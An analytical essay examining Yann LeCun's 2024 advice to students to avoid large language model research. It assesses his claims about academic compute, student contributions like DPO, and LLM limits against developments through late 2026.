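# Yann LeCun's 2024 advice to students not to work on large language models, and the reactions

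## What LeCun said at VivaTech and how people replied

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist and a professor at New York University. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. According to Fortune (2025), he joined Facebook in December 2013 as founding director of its research lab, Fundamental AI Research (FAIR), and by May 2024 he was chief AI scientist of Meta, Facebook's parent company. That month, at the VivaTech technology fair in Paris, he advised students who wanted to build the next generation of AI not to work on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. The advice set off an argument online the same day. He has since repeated it, sometimes in a different form or to different people.

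A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns mainly by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a text. To answer a question, the model predicts one token, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. This is called autoregressive generation. In the conference session *Open Science*, LeCun put the training text at 10 to 20 trillion tokens, which would take a person something like 100,000 years to read. Developers have improved LLMs largely by scaling, which means training them with more computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the network). Proponents of scaling expect it, with refinements, to lead to human-level AI, meaning AI that matches people across the range of things they can do.

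In May 2024 many people in the industry shared that expectation. OpenAI had just released GPT-4o, which could take in sound and images directly as well as text. Meta, where LeCun held a senior position, was also building the kind of model he told students to avoid. Slashdot's *Meta AI Chief Says Large Language Models Will Not Reach Human Intelligence* (2024), a summary of an interview he gave the Financial Times that week, noted that the company had been spending billions of dollars on LLMs. Its latest was Llama 3, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and modify them.

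### The wording and its source

The best-known version of LeCun's advice is "If you are a student interested in building the next generation of AI systems ..." News outlets disagreed about whether he said or wrote this sentence. Analytics India Magazine, in *Yann LeCun Advices Students Getting Into AI Space*, reported that he said both the sentence and the remarks that follow it on stage at VivaTech. VentureBeat quoted only those remarks as speech, including "there's nothing you can bring to the table". The Decoder, in *Meta's LeCun says students interested in next-gen AI shouldn't bother with LLMs*, treated the sentence as something he had written.

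The Decoder was probably right. The famous sentence does not occur in the recording of *Open Science*. About six minutes in, LeCun said something looser and blunter. He explained that he tells PhD students and other young people interested in AI research "do not work on LLM" because there is "no point" now that the subject is "in the hands of product divisions in large companies". He said they should instead work on systems that lift the limitations of LLMs. The famous sentence looks like his own written summary of these remarks.

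The recording includes neither the name of the fair nor a date, but it seems safe to match it to VivaTech. The host speaks of being in France, LeCun mentions a demonstration at Meta's booth, and he gives download figures for Llama 3's first four weeks, which puts the session in the second half of May 2024. His words also nearly match those VentureBeat reported from the fair. VivaTech (2024) listed LeCun among the speakers in its press kit and gave 22, 23 and 24 May as the trade days, followed by a Saturday for the general public with a focus on gaming. He almost certainly spoke on one of the trade days, but which one is unclear from the press accounts.

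LeCun's spoken advice was more specific than the short written version, which reads as a claim that big companies have all the money. He was describing what he tells people who are starting research careers, a smaller group than "students", and he said "product divisions" where the written version has only "large companies". He explained that early in 2023 Meta had set up a product group called GenAI to build Llama and the assistant that runs on it, and had moved 60 or 70 people there from FAIR. That left FAIR free to return to longer-term research. On this account, LLMs had moved from research into product engineering, and LeCun was advising students to do what his own lab had already done.

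### A condition and two claims

LeCun's advice was for students who want to build the next generation of AI systems. It did not address those who want a job making products with LLMs or who simply find them interesting to study. He argued that large companies dominate the field and a student can add nothing to it, and that LLMs have limits that only a different kind of system will overcome.

LeCun's claim that LLMs cannot reach human-level AI is independent of his claim that students can contribute little to them. Even if students can do valuable work on LLMs, the first claim would still give a student who wants to build human-level AI a reason to work on something else. But if LLMs can reach human-level AI, and only companies with very large computing budgets can get them there, the sensible advice would be to join one of those companies, which is close to the opposite of what LeCun recommended.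 His advice therefore depends mostly on the claim about limits. The claim about who can contribute mainly makes the choice easier, since a student who accepts it gives up little by leaving.

LeCun made clear on stage that neither claim meant LLMs were useless. He compared the history of AI to a highway towards human-level intelligence, with exits along the way. Computer vision and speech recognition were exits that had practical importance but were not the main road. LLMs were another "off-ramp", and a very useful one, with a whole industry growing up around it. When the host asked what the point of LLMs was if they were less intelligent than a cat, he answered that a hammer is not as smart as a cat either.

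He also told the audience that perhaps five years from then, around 2029, "nobody in their right mind would use LLMs", because systems of the sort he was working on would have replaced them. None of VentureBeat, The Decoder and Analytics India Magazine reported this prediction, although it is much bolder and much easier to check than the remark they did report.

### The replies

Many of the people who replied on X were unsure what "next-gen AI" meant and suggested their own answers. Those VentureBeat collected included energy-based models (which score how well a possible answer fits the input), state-space models (which read a sequence while keeping a compact running summary of it) and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, a design that had appeared only weeks before. They also included small language models and custom fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model for a particular use.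 These last two are work on language models, so some of the people trying to follow the advice disagreed about what it excluded. One user's list of five next-generation systems ended with artificial general intelligence, which is a goal rather than a method for reaching it. Another user told students to start with statistics, data cleaning and older classification methods, then work forward to generative AI, which includes LLMs.

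VentureBeat blamed LeCun for the confusion, saying he had offered no specific examples. That is fair to the short version of the remark, which is all some people saw online, but not to the full session. About seven minutes after telling students not to work on LLMs, LeCun described his alternative in some detail. He wanted to build world models, which predict the next state of the world from its present state and a proposed action, and to train them with his own method, JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture). He called it "a five or ten year plan" and pointed the audience to a long paper he had written on it two years earlier.

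Some replies agreed with him. The account of Faune, an AI chat app, called the advice an "awesome take" and complained that current systems were inflexible. Others thought the industry was fixated on language models and called them a dead end. One reply compared LLMs to telephone switchboard operators, because an LLM could connect a request to the right specialised system without doing the work itself. Those who disagreed with LeCun said the applications of LLMs were still "barely tapped", and at least one user pointed out that Hinton had recently advised going all in on LLMs.

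The sharpest replies were about LeCun's motive, since Meta was spending heavily on LLMs while he, its chief AI scientist, was telling students not to work on them. One user joked that hearing this from the head of AI at a big company "makes me want to compete". LeCun answered on X that he was working on next-generation systems, not LLMs, so he was really telling students to "compete with me". He added that he would welcome them.

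His answer holds up fairly well. If Meta wanted to keep students away from LLMs, it would hardly give them the parameters of its own, and LeCun told the *Open Science* audience that many of the startups at the fair would have no AI business without open models such as Llama. In the same session he complained that OpenAI had stopped disclosing its work, and asked how anyone would find something better than LLMs if all the laboratories worked in secret. This doesn't prove his motives, and Meta had its own reasons for wanting the industry to build on Llama. But a milder form of the charge, that LeCun was promoting his own research programme, is plainly correct. The Decoder made this point, and he more or less admitted it in his reply on X. His interest in the programme doesn't settle whether it deserves the promotion.

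The replies are poor evidence of what AI researchers thought, because almost all of them came from X users who are unnamed in the coverage, and no named researcher appears in it answering LeCun directly. Analytics India Magazine quoted two people by name alongside LeCun's remark, but did not present their views as responses to it. Mufeed VH, the creator of the coding assistant Devika, wanted developers to move away from the transformer, the network design behind nearly all LLMs, because everyone was doing the same thing. Dan Hou, an AI adviser, suspected that GPT-4o's ability to learn from sound and video left a lot of room for improvement.

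### How the advice changed

LeCun repeated the advice the following February at a conference on AI, science and society in Paris. IP Paris's *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit* described the conference as unprecedented in the number of influential researchers it gathered. HEC Paris quoted the new version: "If you are interested in human-level AI, don't work on LLMs!" This time his audience consisted of decision-makers and established scientists as well as PhD students. In this version he no longer mentioned students or large companies, but kept the claim about the limits of LLMs and addressed it to anyone interested in human-level AI.

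He also argued that researchers should abandon generative models in general, along with reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. HEC Paris observed that the whole industry was moving the other way, and gave OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 as examples. Three months later, he ruled out reaching human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" in an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. The word "just" makes this a weaker claim than saying that LLMs will play no part in reaching human-level AI, and LeCun has moved between the two claims.

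At the end of 2025, LeCun left Meta and became executive chairman of AMI Labs, a Paris startup that raised just over $1 billion in March 2026 to pursue his alternative to language models (ActuIA, 2026). He continued to discourage students from working on language models after he left, which counts against the old suspicion that he was doing so to protect Meta's. But he now had a financial interest in the alternative, where before his interest had been mainly scientific.

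During 2026 LeCun put more stress on the physical world. Brown University (2026) reported him arguing that systems able to take safe and meaningful actions will have to learn from images, video, audio and scientific data, which LLM developers tend to neglect. In April he wrote on X, "I never said LLMs were not useful" (reproduced in traeai, 2026). He said they were useful, particularly with all the additions developers kept making to them, but that a future full of robots needed AI that could predict the effects of its actions. LLMs had considerably more of these additions in 2026 than when he described them in 2024.

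He returned to VivaTech on 17 June 2026 for a public interview with Steven Levy of Wired. There he used the term "LLM-pilled" for people who believe that scaling LLMs leads to superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. He had used the same term with the New York Times some months earlier. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he granted that LLMs were superhuman at translation and some kinds of coding, but insisted that they offered no path to human-level intelligence. Iakovou noted in *Yann LeCun wants to move artificial intelligence beyond the monoculture of LLMs* that LeCun uses LLMs himself.

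In 2024 LeCun had given the large companies' hold on LLMs as one reason for students to work on something else. In 2026 he argued that the companies were themselves making a mistake, and that their rivalry explained it. He said the laboratories hire the same engineers from one another and chase the same benchmarks, so none of them can risk trying anything else.

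## Can students contribute to research on language models?

LeCun only outlined his reason for saying that students have nothing to bring to LLMs. Filled in, his argument is that progress on LLMs takes computation and data on a scale that only large companies can afford, and that students, who have neither, can therefore add nothing.

Whether LeCun is right depends on what counts as a contribution. His argument is very strong against students who want to train a model that competes with the best. It is much weaker against those who want to invent a method that the builders of the best models adopt, or to find out how LLMs work and where they fail.

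### The gap in computing power

Companies build nearly all the leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, counts 95 notable models from 2025. Companies built 87 of them, companies and universities together built five, and universities alone built one. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand, so the list isn't exhaustive, but no sensible change to it would close the gap between companies and universities.

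Training a leading language model costs far more than students can afford. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a leading 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost about $490 million and took 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which are graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI training. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *$100K or 100 Days*, asked 50 academic researchers, most of them PhD students, what hardware they could use for a project. They typically reported having four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget to rent more in the cloud. Even if all four were H100s, training Grok 4 on them would take about 7,000 years.

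That survey was small, and the researchers recruited people by word of mouth and on social media. But its result is consistent with an older and larger survey, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023), in which 62% of respondents had fewer than eight GPUs. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to 1.7 million H100 GPUs at the end of 2025. Public programmes help some people. A US pilot programme supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026).

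A student who only wants to invent a method might think the price of a full training run is irrelevant. It mostly is, but companies also outspend universities on the search for ideas. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it went on the final training of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. They found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies. (Denain and Wu are both graduate students, which is a small point on the other side.)

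### Student methods in company models

The most awkward counterexample for LeCun is direct preference optimization (DPO), because Meta adopted it. After an LLM has learned to predict text, developers train it further so that its answers suit people. Before DPO, the standard method was to collect people's choices between pairs of answers, train a second network (the reward model) to predict those choices, and then use reinforcement learning to make the LLM produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This is complicated and often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers could skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning.

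Their main step was algebra, which needs no GPUs at all. They took a known formula for the best possible LLM under a given reward and rearranged it to express the reward in terms of the LLM:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here *r* is the reward for answer *y* to question *x*, π is the probability that the LLM gives that answer, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability before this stage of training. β controls how closely the LLM must stay to its earlier behavior. *Z*(*x*) takes a lot of computation to estimate, but it is the same for every answer to a given question. The usual mathematical model of human choices depends only on the difference in reward between two answers, so *Z*(*x*) cancels out. Developers can then train the LLM directly on people's choices, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

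"Direct Preference Optimization" had three joint first authors, all doctoral students at Stanford. They tested the method, DPO, on models with up to 6 billion parameters, using existing datasets. GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries of Reddit posts better than the reference summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement learning method. They left open whether DPO would work on models many times larger.

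Meta had the hardware to test DPO on large models. Meta (2024) released Llama 3 on 18 April, about five weeks before VivaTech, and Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* lists DPO among the methods used on the chat version. In July, the company's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reported that DPO needed less computation than PPO on large models and performed better. LeCun was wrong to tell students they had nothing to bring to the table, because his own employer's newest LLM already relied partly on a method that students had invented. However, Interconnects' *Llama 3* attributed most of the model's improvement to cleaner data rather than training methods.

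FlashAttention and SWE-bench are two more cases like DPO. In 2022 Tri Dao, then a doctoral student at Stanford, and his colleagues published FlashAttention, which reorganises a central calculation in transformers so that the GPU spends less time moving data in and out of memory and produces the same result faster. Khandelwal and colleagues class it as a "free-lunch" method and used it in their own experiments. In 2023 Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues, mostly at Princeton, released SWE-bench, a test made from 2,294 real software problems on GitHub. The best model they first tested solved about 2% of them. Building the test required careful collecting and checking but no giant training run. AI companies later advertised their models' scores on it.

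### Cheap experiments on open-weight models

A more recent case shows that students can do a lot cheaply, but also how much they rely on models built by companies. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 models showed that an LLM can solve harder problems if it writes out more reasoning before it answers, but OpenAI did not disclose its method. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), mainly from Stanford and the University of Washington, looked for the simplest way to get the same effect. They started with 59,000 questions and cut them to 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well made. They collected worked reasoning for each from Google's Gemini, then trained Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the results.

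The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which would cost a few tens of dollars at typical cloud prices, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). The group also found an easy way to make the model reason for longer. Whenever it was about to stop, their software replaced the stop signal with the word "Wait", and the model often then corrected a mistake.

On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, the model's score rose from 26.7% to 56.7%, compared with 44.6% for OpenAI's o1-preview. The competition has only 30 problems, so the model led by fewer than four. o1-preview was well ahead on a test of PhD-level science, and the full o1 scored higher than the model on both tests.

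The price is a bit misleading, because it leaves out what Alibaba had paid to train the original model and what Google had paid to build the one that supplied the reasoning. Students could not have done this without the companies. But they did learn something of general use. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over the chosen 1,000, while training on 1,000 picked at random gave much worse results.

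Open-weight models make this sort of work possible. A student using a closed model can usually do little more than send it text and read the reply. With an open-weight model's parameters on a university machine, the student can train the model further, examine its internal values as it runs, or repeat an experiment later on exactly the same model. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that Llama was the most commonly used model in the papers from 2022 to 2024 that they studied.

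This leaves students dependent on what companies choose to release. According to Stanford HAI, developers published no training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025. That makes it hard to study how training produced a particular behaviour. Students can get round this by training small models from scratch. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated that four older Nvidia chips (A100s) could reproduce the billion-parameter model Pythia-1B in 18 days. A version with 6.9 billion parameters would take 170 days, too long for most projects.

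Beyond these individual successes, Hao and colleagues counted 4,851 papers from academia and 1,425 from industry on foundation models, a category that includes LLMs. Accepted papers typically used four GPUs, about what Khandelwal's respondents had. The number of papers is a poor measure of their value, but *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) compared papers' hardware with their citations at three leading conferences on language processing. In 2020–2023, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84–90% of the total computing capability but only 27–32% of the citations. Those papers were still about 1.6 times as likely as the rest to be among the most cited tenth.

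The comparison covers only papers that disclosed enough about their hardware, and citations don't show that a leading model adopted a paper's method. Adoption has become hard to measure because several of the leading companies now publish much less about how they train their models. Outsiders know that Llama 3 used DPO because Meta said so. So although there is strong, current evidence that students can learn things about LLMs, the evidence that leading models still depend on student methods is mostly from 2024 or earlier.

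### When AI systems do the research

The leading laboratories now use AI systems for part of their research, which gives LeCun's argument some support it did not have in 2024. Students used to benefit from companies' limited staff, which always left modest, promising projects that nobody at a large laboratory had time for. If AI systems can take on those projects, a company with more chips has, in effect, more researchers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) at once. Companies would need many of those agents for their customers, but even a small share would far outnumber the world's doctoral students in AI.

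Students can use AI systems too, and one with a good idea can now write the code for an experiment much faster. But the chips to run the experiment on are still scarce, which probably makes it harder for a student to find a method before a company that is already looking for it. This disadvantage should matter less for testing models, where part of the value is independence from companies that have an interest in how their own models score. Students working on world models face the same problem as those working on LLMs, because companies can use AI systems for that research too.

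### Untapped applications

The critics who called the applications of LLMs "barely tapped" were partly right. VentureBeat listed prompting, jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its restrictions) and accessibility as areas where people still had much to learn, and a student who wants to make LLMs useful to more people had good reason to ignore LeCun. But he was addressing people who want to build the successors to LLMs, and unexplored applications give them no reason to work on LLMs. Jailbreaking is a partial exception, because it can reveal how models fail, which is useful to someone designing a successor.

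Louis Castricato was in his eighth year of studying LLMs when he gave up his doctorate at Brown University to found Overworld, a startup that builds world models for video games. He thought the time for fundamental research on LLMs had passed. "Now it's just applications," he told the Associated Press, in a story Fortune published as *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026).

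Castricato's career is close to what LeCun recommended and shows that at least one experienced student came to a similar view, but it is weak evidence that the view is correct. He now has a company to promote, and because he left academic research, his choice doesn't show that world models are a better subject for a student who stays. Overworld's game scenes, which change as a player moves through them, are also quite different from the planning systems LeCun wants.

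### Does the argument rule out world models too?

If a lack of computation and data is a reason to avoid LLMs, it seems to be a reason to avoid world models too. Fortune (2026) described developers training world models on millions of hours of video, and a student with four GPUs is no better placed to do that than to build a model like Grok. Blaine Fisher of Tulane University, quoted by The Decoder, pointed out that world models also need physical hardware such as robots, and that the demand for data was already hard to meet for language models.

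Researchers can train small world models, such as LeWorldModel, on a single GPU. A student can test an idea on one of these and leave the larger trial to someone with more money. But "Direct Preference Optimization" (DPO) took the same approach with LLMs. The difference in hardware between the two fields is much smaller than LeCun's remark implies.

LeCun could instead argue that world models are at an earlier stage. Researchers have not settled on the basic methods and fewer people are competing to find them, so one good idea might change more. His remark about "product divisions" fits this argument well. The argument is a reasonable one about where a student's work might matter most, but it helps a student who wants to build human-level AI only if world models are a better route there than LLMs.

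## Can language models reach human-level intelligence?

In spring 2024, LeCun gave his fullest account of why he thinks LLMs will not reach human-level AI. In *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), the slides for a lecture at Harvard on 28 March, he called LLMs "doomed", and he gave the Financial Times a shorter list of their failings in the week of VivaTech. Most of his reasons are claims about what LLMs cannot do, which makes them easier to check than most arguments about the future of AI. By late 2026, some of these claims had plainly proved false.

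### Four missing abilities

LeCun told the Financial Times that LLMs do not understand the physical world and have no lasting memory. He also said that they cannot reason "in any reasonable definition of the term" or plan by breaking a goal into smaller ones.

LeCun's oldest complaint about language models is that they don't understand the physical world. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. He thought no text explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. GPT-4 could answer such questions about a year later. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, cited the prediction in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* as an example of sceptics underrating these models. The prediction was clearly wrong, and text evidently contains more about how objects behave than LeCun had thought.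 But describing what happens to a pushed object is a different skill from pushing it, and others also saw a gap. Demis Hassabis, whose company Google DeepMind builds LLMs, said that same week that they did not understand "the spatial context you're in".

LeCun was right about memory in the models themselves. An LLM's parameters stay the same while people use it, so it retains nothing from one conversation to the next. Developers work around this with software that saves notes and adds the relevant ones to the model's input. Nobody has shown whether this is enough for human-level AI.

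LeCun said that what looks like reasoning in an LLM is "mostly" the use of knowledge from its training data. He also argued that an LLM does a constant amount of computation between input and output. This is roughly true of each token, but a model that writes out thousands of tokens of working before it answers does thousands of times as much computation as one that answers at once. OpenAI's o1, released four months after the interview, works this way.

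LeCun's example of hierarchical planning was a trip from his office in New York to Paris. Getting to Paris requires getting to the airport, which requires finding a taxi, which requires going down to the street. At each level, a person roughly predicts where each option leads and ignores the details of the levels below. LeCun thinks LLMs lack a model that can make such predictions. He told his audience at Brown University in April 2026 that almost none of today's agents could predict the outcome of their actions, and that this might make them dangerous.

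Agents built on LLMs do write plans, divide them into parts and revise them. A coding agent can also run its program and see the result, so it has less need to predict what the program will do. This approach works well where mistakes are easy to undo, but much worse for tasks like driving, where a mistake can be irreversible.

### Do errors pile up?

LeCun's best-known argument against LLMs is mathematical. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, that these errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from one. An answer of *n* tokens is then fully correct with probability

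$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If each token has an independent 1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being right, and a 1,000-token answer has a chance of about 0.004%. LeCun concluded that the problem was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the model never corrects itself. If *e* is 0.01 and the model corrects 95% of its errors, the effective *e* falls to 0.0005, and the chance that a 1,000-token answer is fully correct rises to 61%. The table shows this chance at different rates of correction, with the same starting *e*.

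| Errors repaired | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 95% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.5% | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

If a model corrects some of its errors, its chance of giving a correct answer still falls as the answer gets longer, but more slowly. To keep the same chance over an answer ten times as long, the model has to leave a tenth as many errors uncorrected per token. LeCun's argument therefore depends on how well models correct themselves in practice, which the formula doesn't measure.

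Tokens also differ in importance. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes one error rate for a few "key" tokens that the answer depends on and a much lower one for the rest. If a 1,000-token answer has 50 key tokens that go wrong 1% of the time, and the others go wrong once in 100,000, the whole answer is right about 60% of the time. However, accuracy still falls steeply as answers get longer if the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length.

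*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used LeCun's formula to calculate how long a task a model can complete at a given accuracy. Under the same assumptions, a model that gets 99% of steps right can do 69 steps before its chance of a perfect run drops below half, while one that gets 99.9% right can do 693. The formula that LeCun used to argue that LLMs are doomed therefore also implies that small gains in accuracy make much longer tasks possible.

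They then tested models on a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. Each model was given a list of common words, each paired with a number, and had to report a running total as the researchers named one word at a time. Qwen3-32B got the first step right almost every time, but when it had to answer without writing out any working, its chance of having made no mistakes fell below half within 15 turns.

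This was worse than LeCun's formula predicts, because the error rate rose as the task went on. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes of their own. Larger models had the same weakness, but models trained to reason before answering did not. The reasoning models could also do far more steps in a single turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps, while its reasoning version, R1, managed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100. Reasoning models still produce one token at a time, so different training fixed much of the problem without the redesign LeCun had in mind.

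Newer research gives LeCun some support. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) treats detecting, locating and repairing an error as separate abilities, and suggests that stronger models make deeper errors that are harder for them to fix without outside help. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) describes the inability to take back an early mistake as the main structural weakness of autoregressive generation. A repair rate of 95% may be too high for a model working alone, but it is probably too low for one with access to a program that reports every mistake.

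### A child's eyes and a model's text

LeCun also argues that text contains too little information. In the Harvard lecture he estimated that a child is awake for 16,000 hours in its first four years, and that the two million fibres of its optic nerves each carry about 10 bytes a second. That comes to 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes. He estimated an LLM's training text at 10 trillion tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes. By these estimates, the child has seen about 50 times as much data.

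LeCun has sometimes claimed a smaller gap between the amount of data a child sees and the amount used to train an LLM. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* quotes him as saying that a four-year-old has seen "as much data as the biggest LLM". He still concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

Raw bytes are a poor measure of information. By LeCun's estimate, a child who looks at a wall for a minute receives over a billion bytes, but the child learns almost nothing from them. A page of a physics textbook is a few thousand bytes, and it may contain ideas that took generations to develop. LeCun's own research programme relies on this difference. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he told James Manyika of Google that most of the detail in a video is impossible to predict and that a good system should discard it. If so, he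 should not count that detail as an advantage for the child.

Blind children also complicate the comparison, since they grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else without any visual data. LeCun answers that they learn through touch. That may be true, but it makes the number of bytes through the optic nerve look even less important. Still, he has good reason to think that people know many things they never write down, such as how hard to grip a wet glass.

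### The case for scaling

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* that deep learning "got predictably better with scale", a claim about neural networks in general. The Financial Times reported that he saw LLMs as a vital step towards artificial general intelligence, but not whether he thought other steps were needed.

Hinton goes further than Altman in crediting LLMs with understanding. An X user replying to LeCun attributed to Hinton the advice to go all in on LLMs, which fits what Hinton has said elsewhere. He told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in October 2023 that a model has to understand a sentence to predict its next word well. LeCun accepts something similar for video. He told Manyika he had spent at least ten years hoping that a system trained to predict video would come to understand how the world works, and was surprised how well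 prediction worked for text.

Aschenbrenner made the most detailed forecast. He estimated how much computation and better algorithms had improved models from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and projected the same rate forward. He concluded that by 2027 models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher, which he said "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". Extending the trend does not explain why progress on written tests should carry over to everything people can do. But he also expected large gains from "unhobbling", his term for letting models reason at length, use tools and work as agents, and that prediction has held up very well.

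Others hoped that models such as GPT-4o would escape the limits of text by training on sound and images. LeCun objects that such models still learn by predicting tokens, whatever the tokens stand for. A model can give a probability to every possible next word because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible next frame of a video. LeCun told Manyika that attempts to "tokenize the world" do not work that well. This is a serious objection to learning physics by generating video, but a weaker one against a model that only has to read an image and answer a question about it.

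### The Riemann hypothesis and paid work

On one of his Harvard slides, LeCun demonstrated Meta's image generator with a prompt for a picture of a mathematician proving the Riemann hypothesis with the help of an intelligent robot. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reported that all 175,187 files passed Lean's own checker without an error, and that the parts on which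 the theorems depend also passed an independently written checker.

This is hard to reconcile with the error argument. If each line had carried even a one-in-ten-million chance of an uncorrected mistake, a proof this long would have been sound less than a fifth of the time. The proof could still succeed because Lean rejects faulty steps, so the model can try again. LeCun himself told Manyika that a system can run and check proofs and programs. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that mathematicians had retracted several AI results that lacked a Lean certificate but none that had one. Most work outside mathematics and programming has no checker this strict.

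Alpöge's part was substantial. According to the statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he had Claude work on combining two ideas from a simpler setting and guided it to the right analogy, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that the work took months of expert guidance. Claude therefore did not do the mathematics entirely by itself, but LeCun's claim that LLMs cannot reason in any reasonable sense of the word is no longer tenable for systems like Claude.

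Progress on ordinary work has been nearly as fast. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects, which take many steps and some planning, and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 still fell short on most projects, and the index covers only work that people can do at a computer.

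### An odd superintelligence

Elon Musk reacted to the proof by announcing that superintelligence had arrived. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that it was arriving soon, according to *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026). *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports LeCun's view that an AI that still cannot drive is "une drôle de superintelligence", an odd superintelligence. According to the Telugu-language news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026), LeCun said that a 17-year-old can learn to drive with 20 hours of practice, while there are still no level-5 self-driving cars, and that robots come nowhere near what an eight-year-old can do without training.

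He had made the same comparison at Harvard in 2024 and, as Fortune (2026) reported, at Davos in January 2026. It is a good answer to Musk, but it needs qualifying, because some cars already drive themselves. A level-5 car could drive anywhere a person could, while a level-4 car drives itself only in certain places and conditions. Waymo, Google's sister company, has carried members of the public in level-4 cars with nobody at the wheel since 2020, and Andhrajyothy puts Tesla's Cybercab at level 4 too. But no system can learn to drive in 20 hours and then drive anywhere a person could. LeCun said in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* that even millions of hours of recorded human driving had not been enough for a system to learn by imitation.

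The teenager has had 17 years to learn how objects move, so the 20 hours are only part of the training. LeCun would agree, since he thinks people build their world models during those years. His comparison of robots with children is harder to interpret, because a robot may fail for lack of good hands or durable motors. Musk has blamed safety, design and durability for the slow production of Tesla's Optimus robots. Still, no household robot can do what a child does in an unfamiliar kitchen, and human-level AI would have to do that.

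LeCun has an explanation for why AI can do famous mathematics before it can do housework. He told Manyika that human intelligence is "not general at all", because if it were, a $30 gadget could not beat us at chess. Some things, such as symbolic integration, are hard for people but not especially hard to compute. By this reasoning, the Riemann proof is weaker evidence of a machine's intelligence than we might think. But the argument weakens his point about cars. If all intelligence is specialised, a system that does research mathematics but can't drive has different specialities from ours, so we can't conclude that it lacks intelligence.

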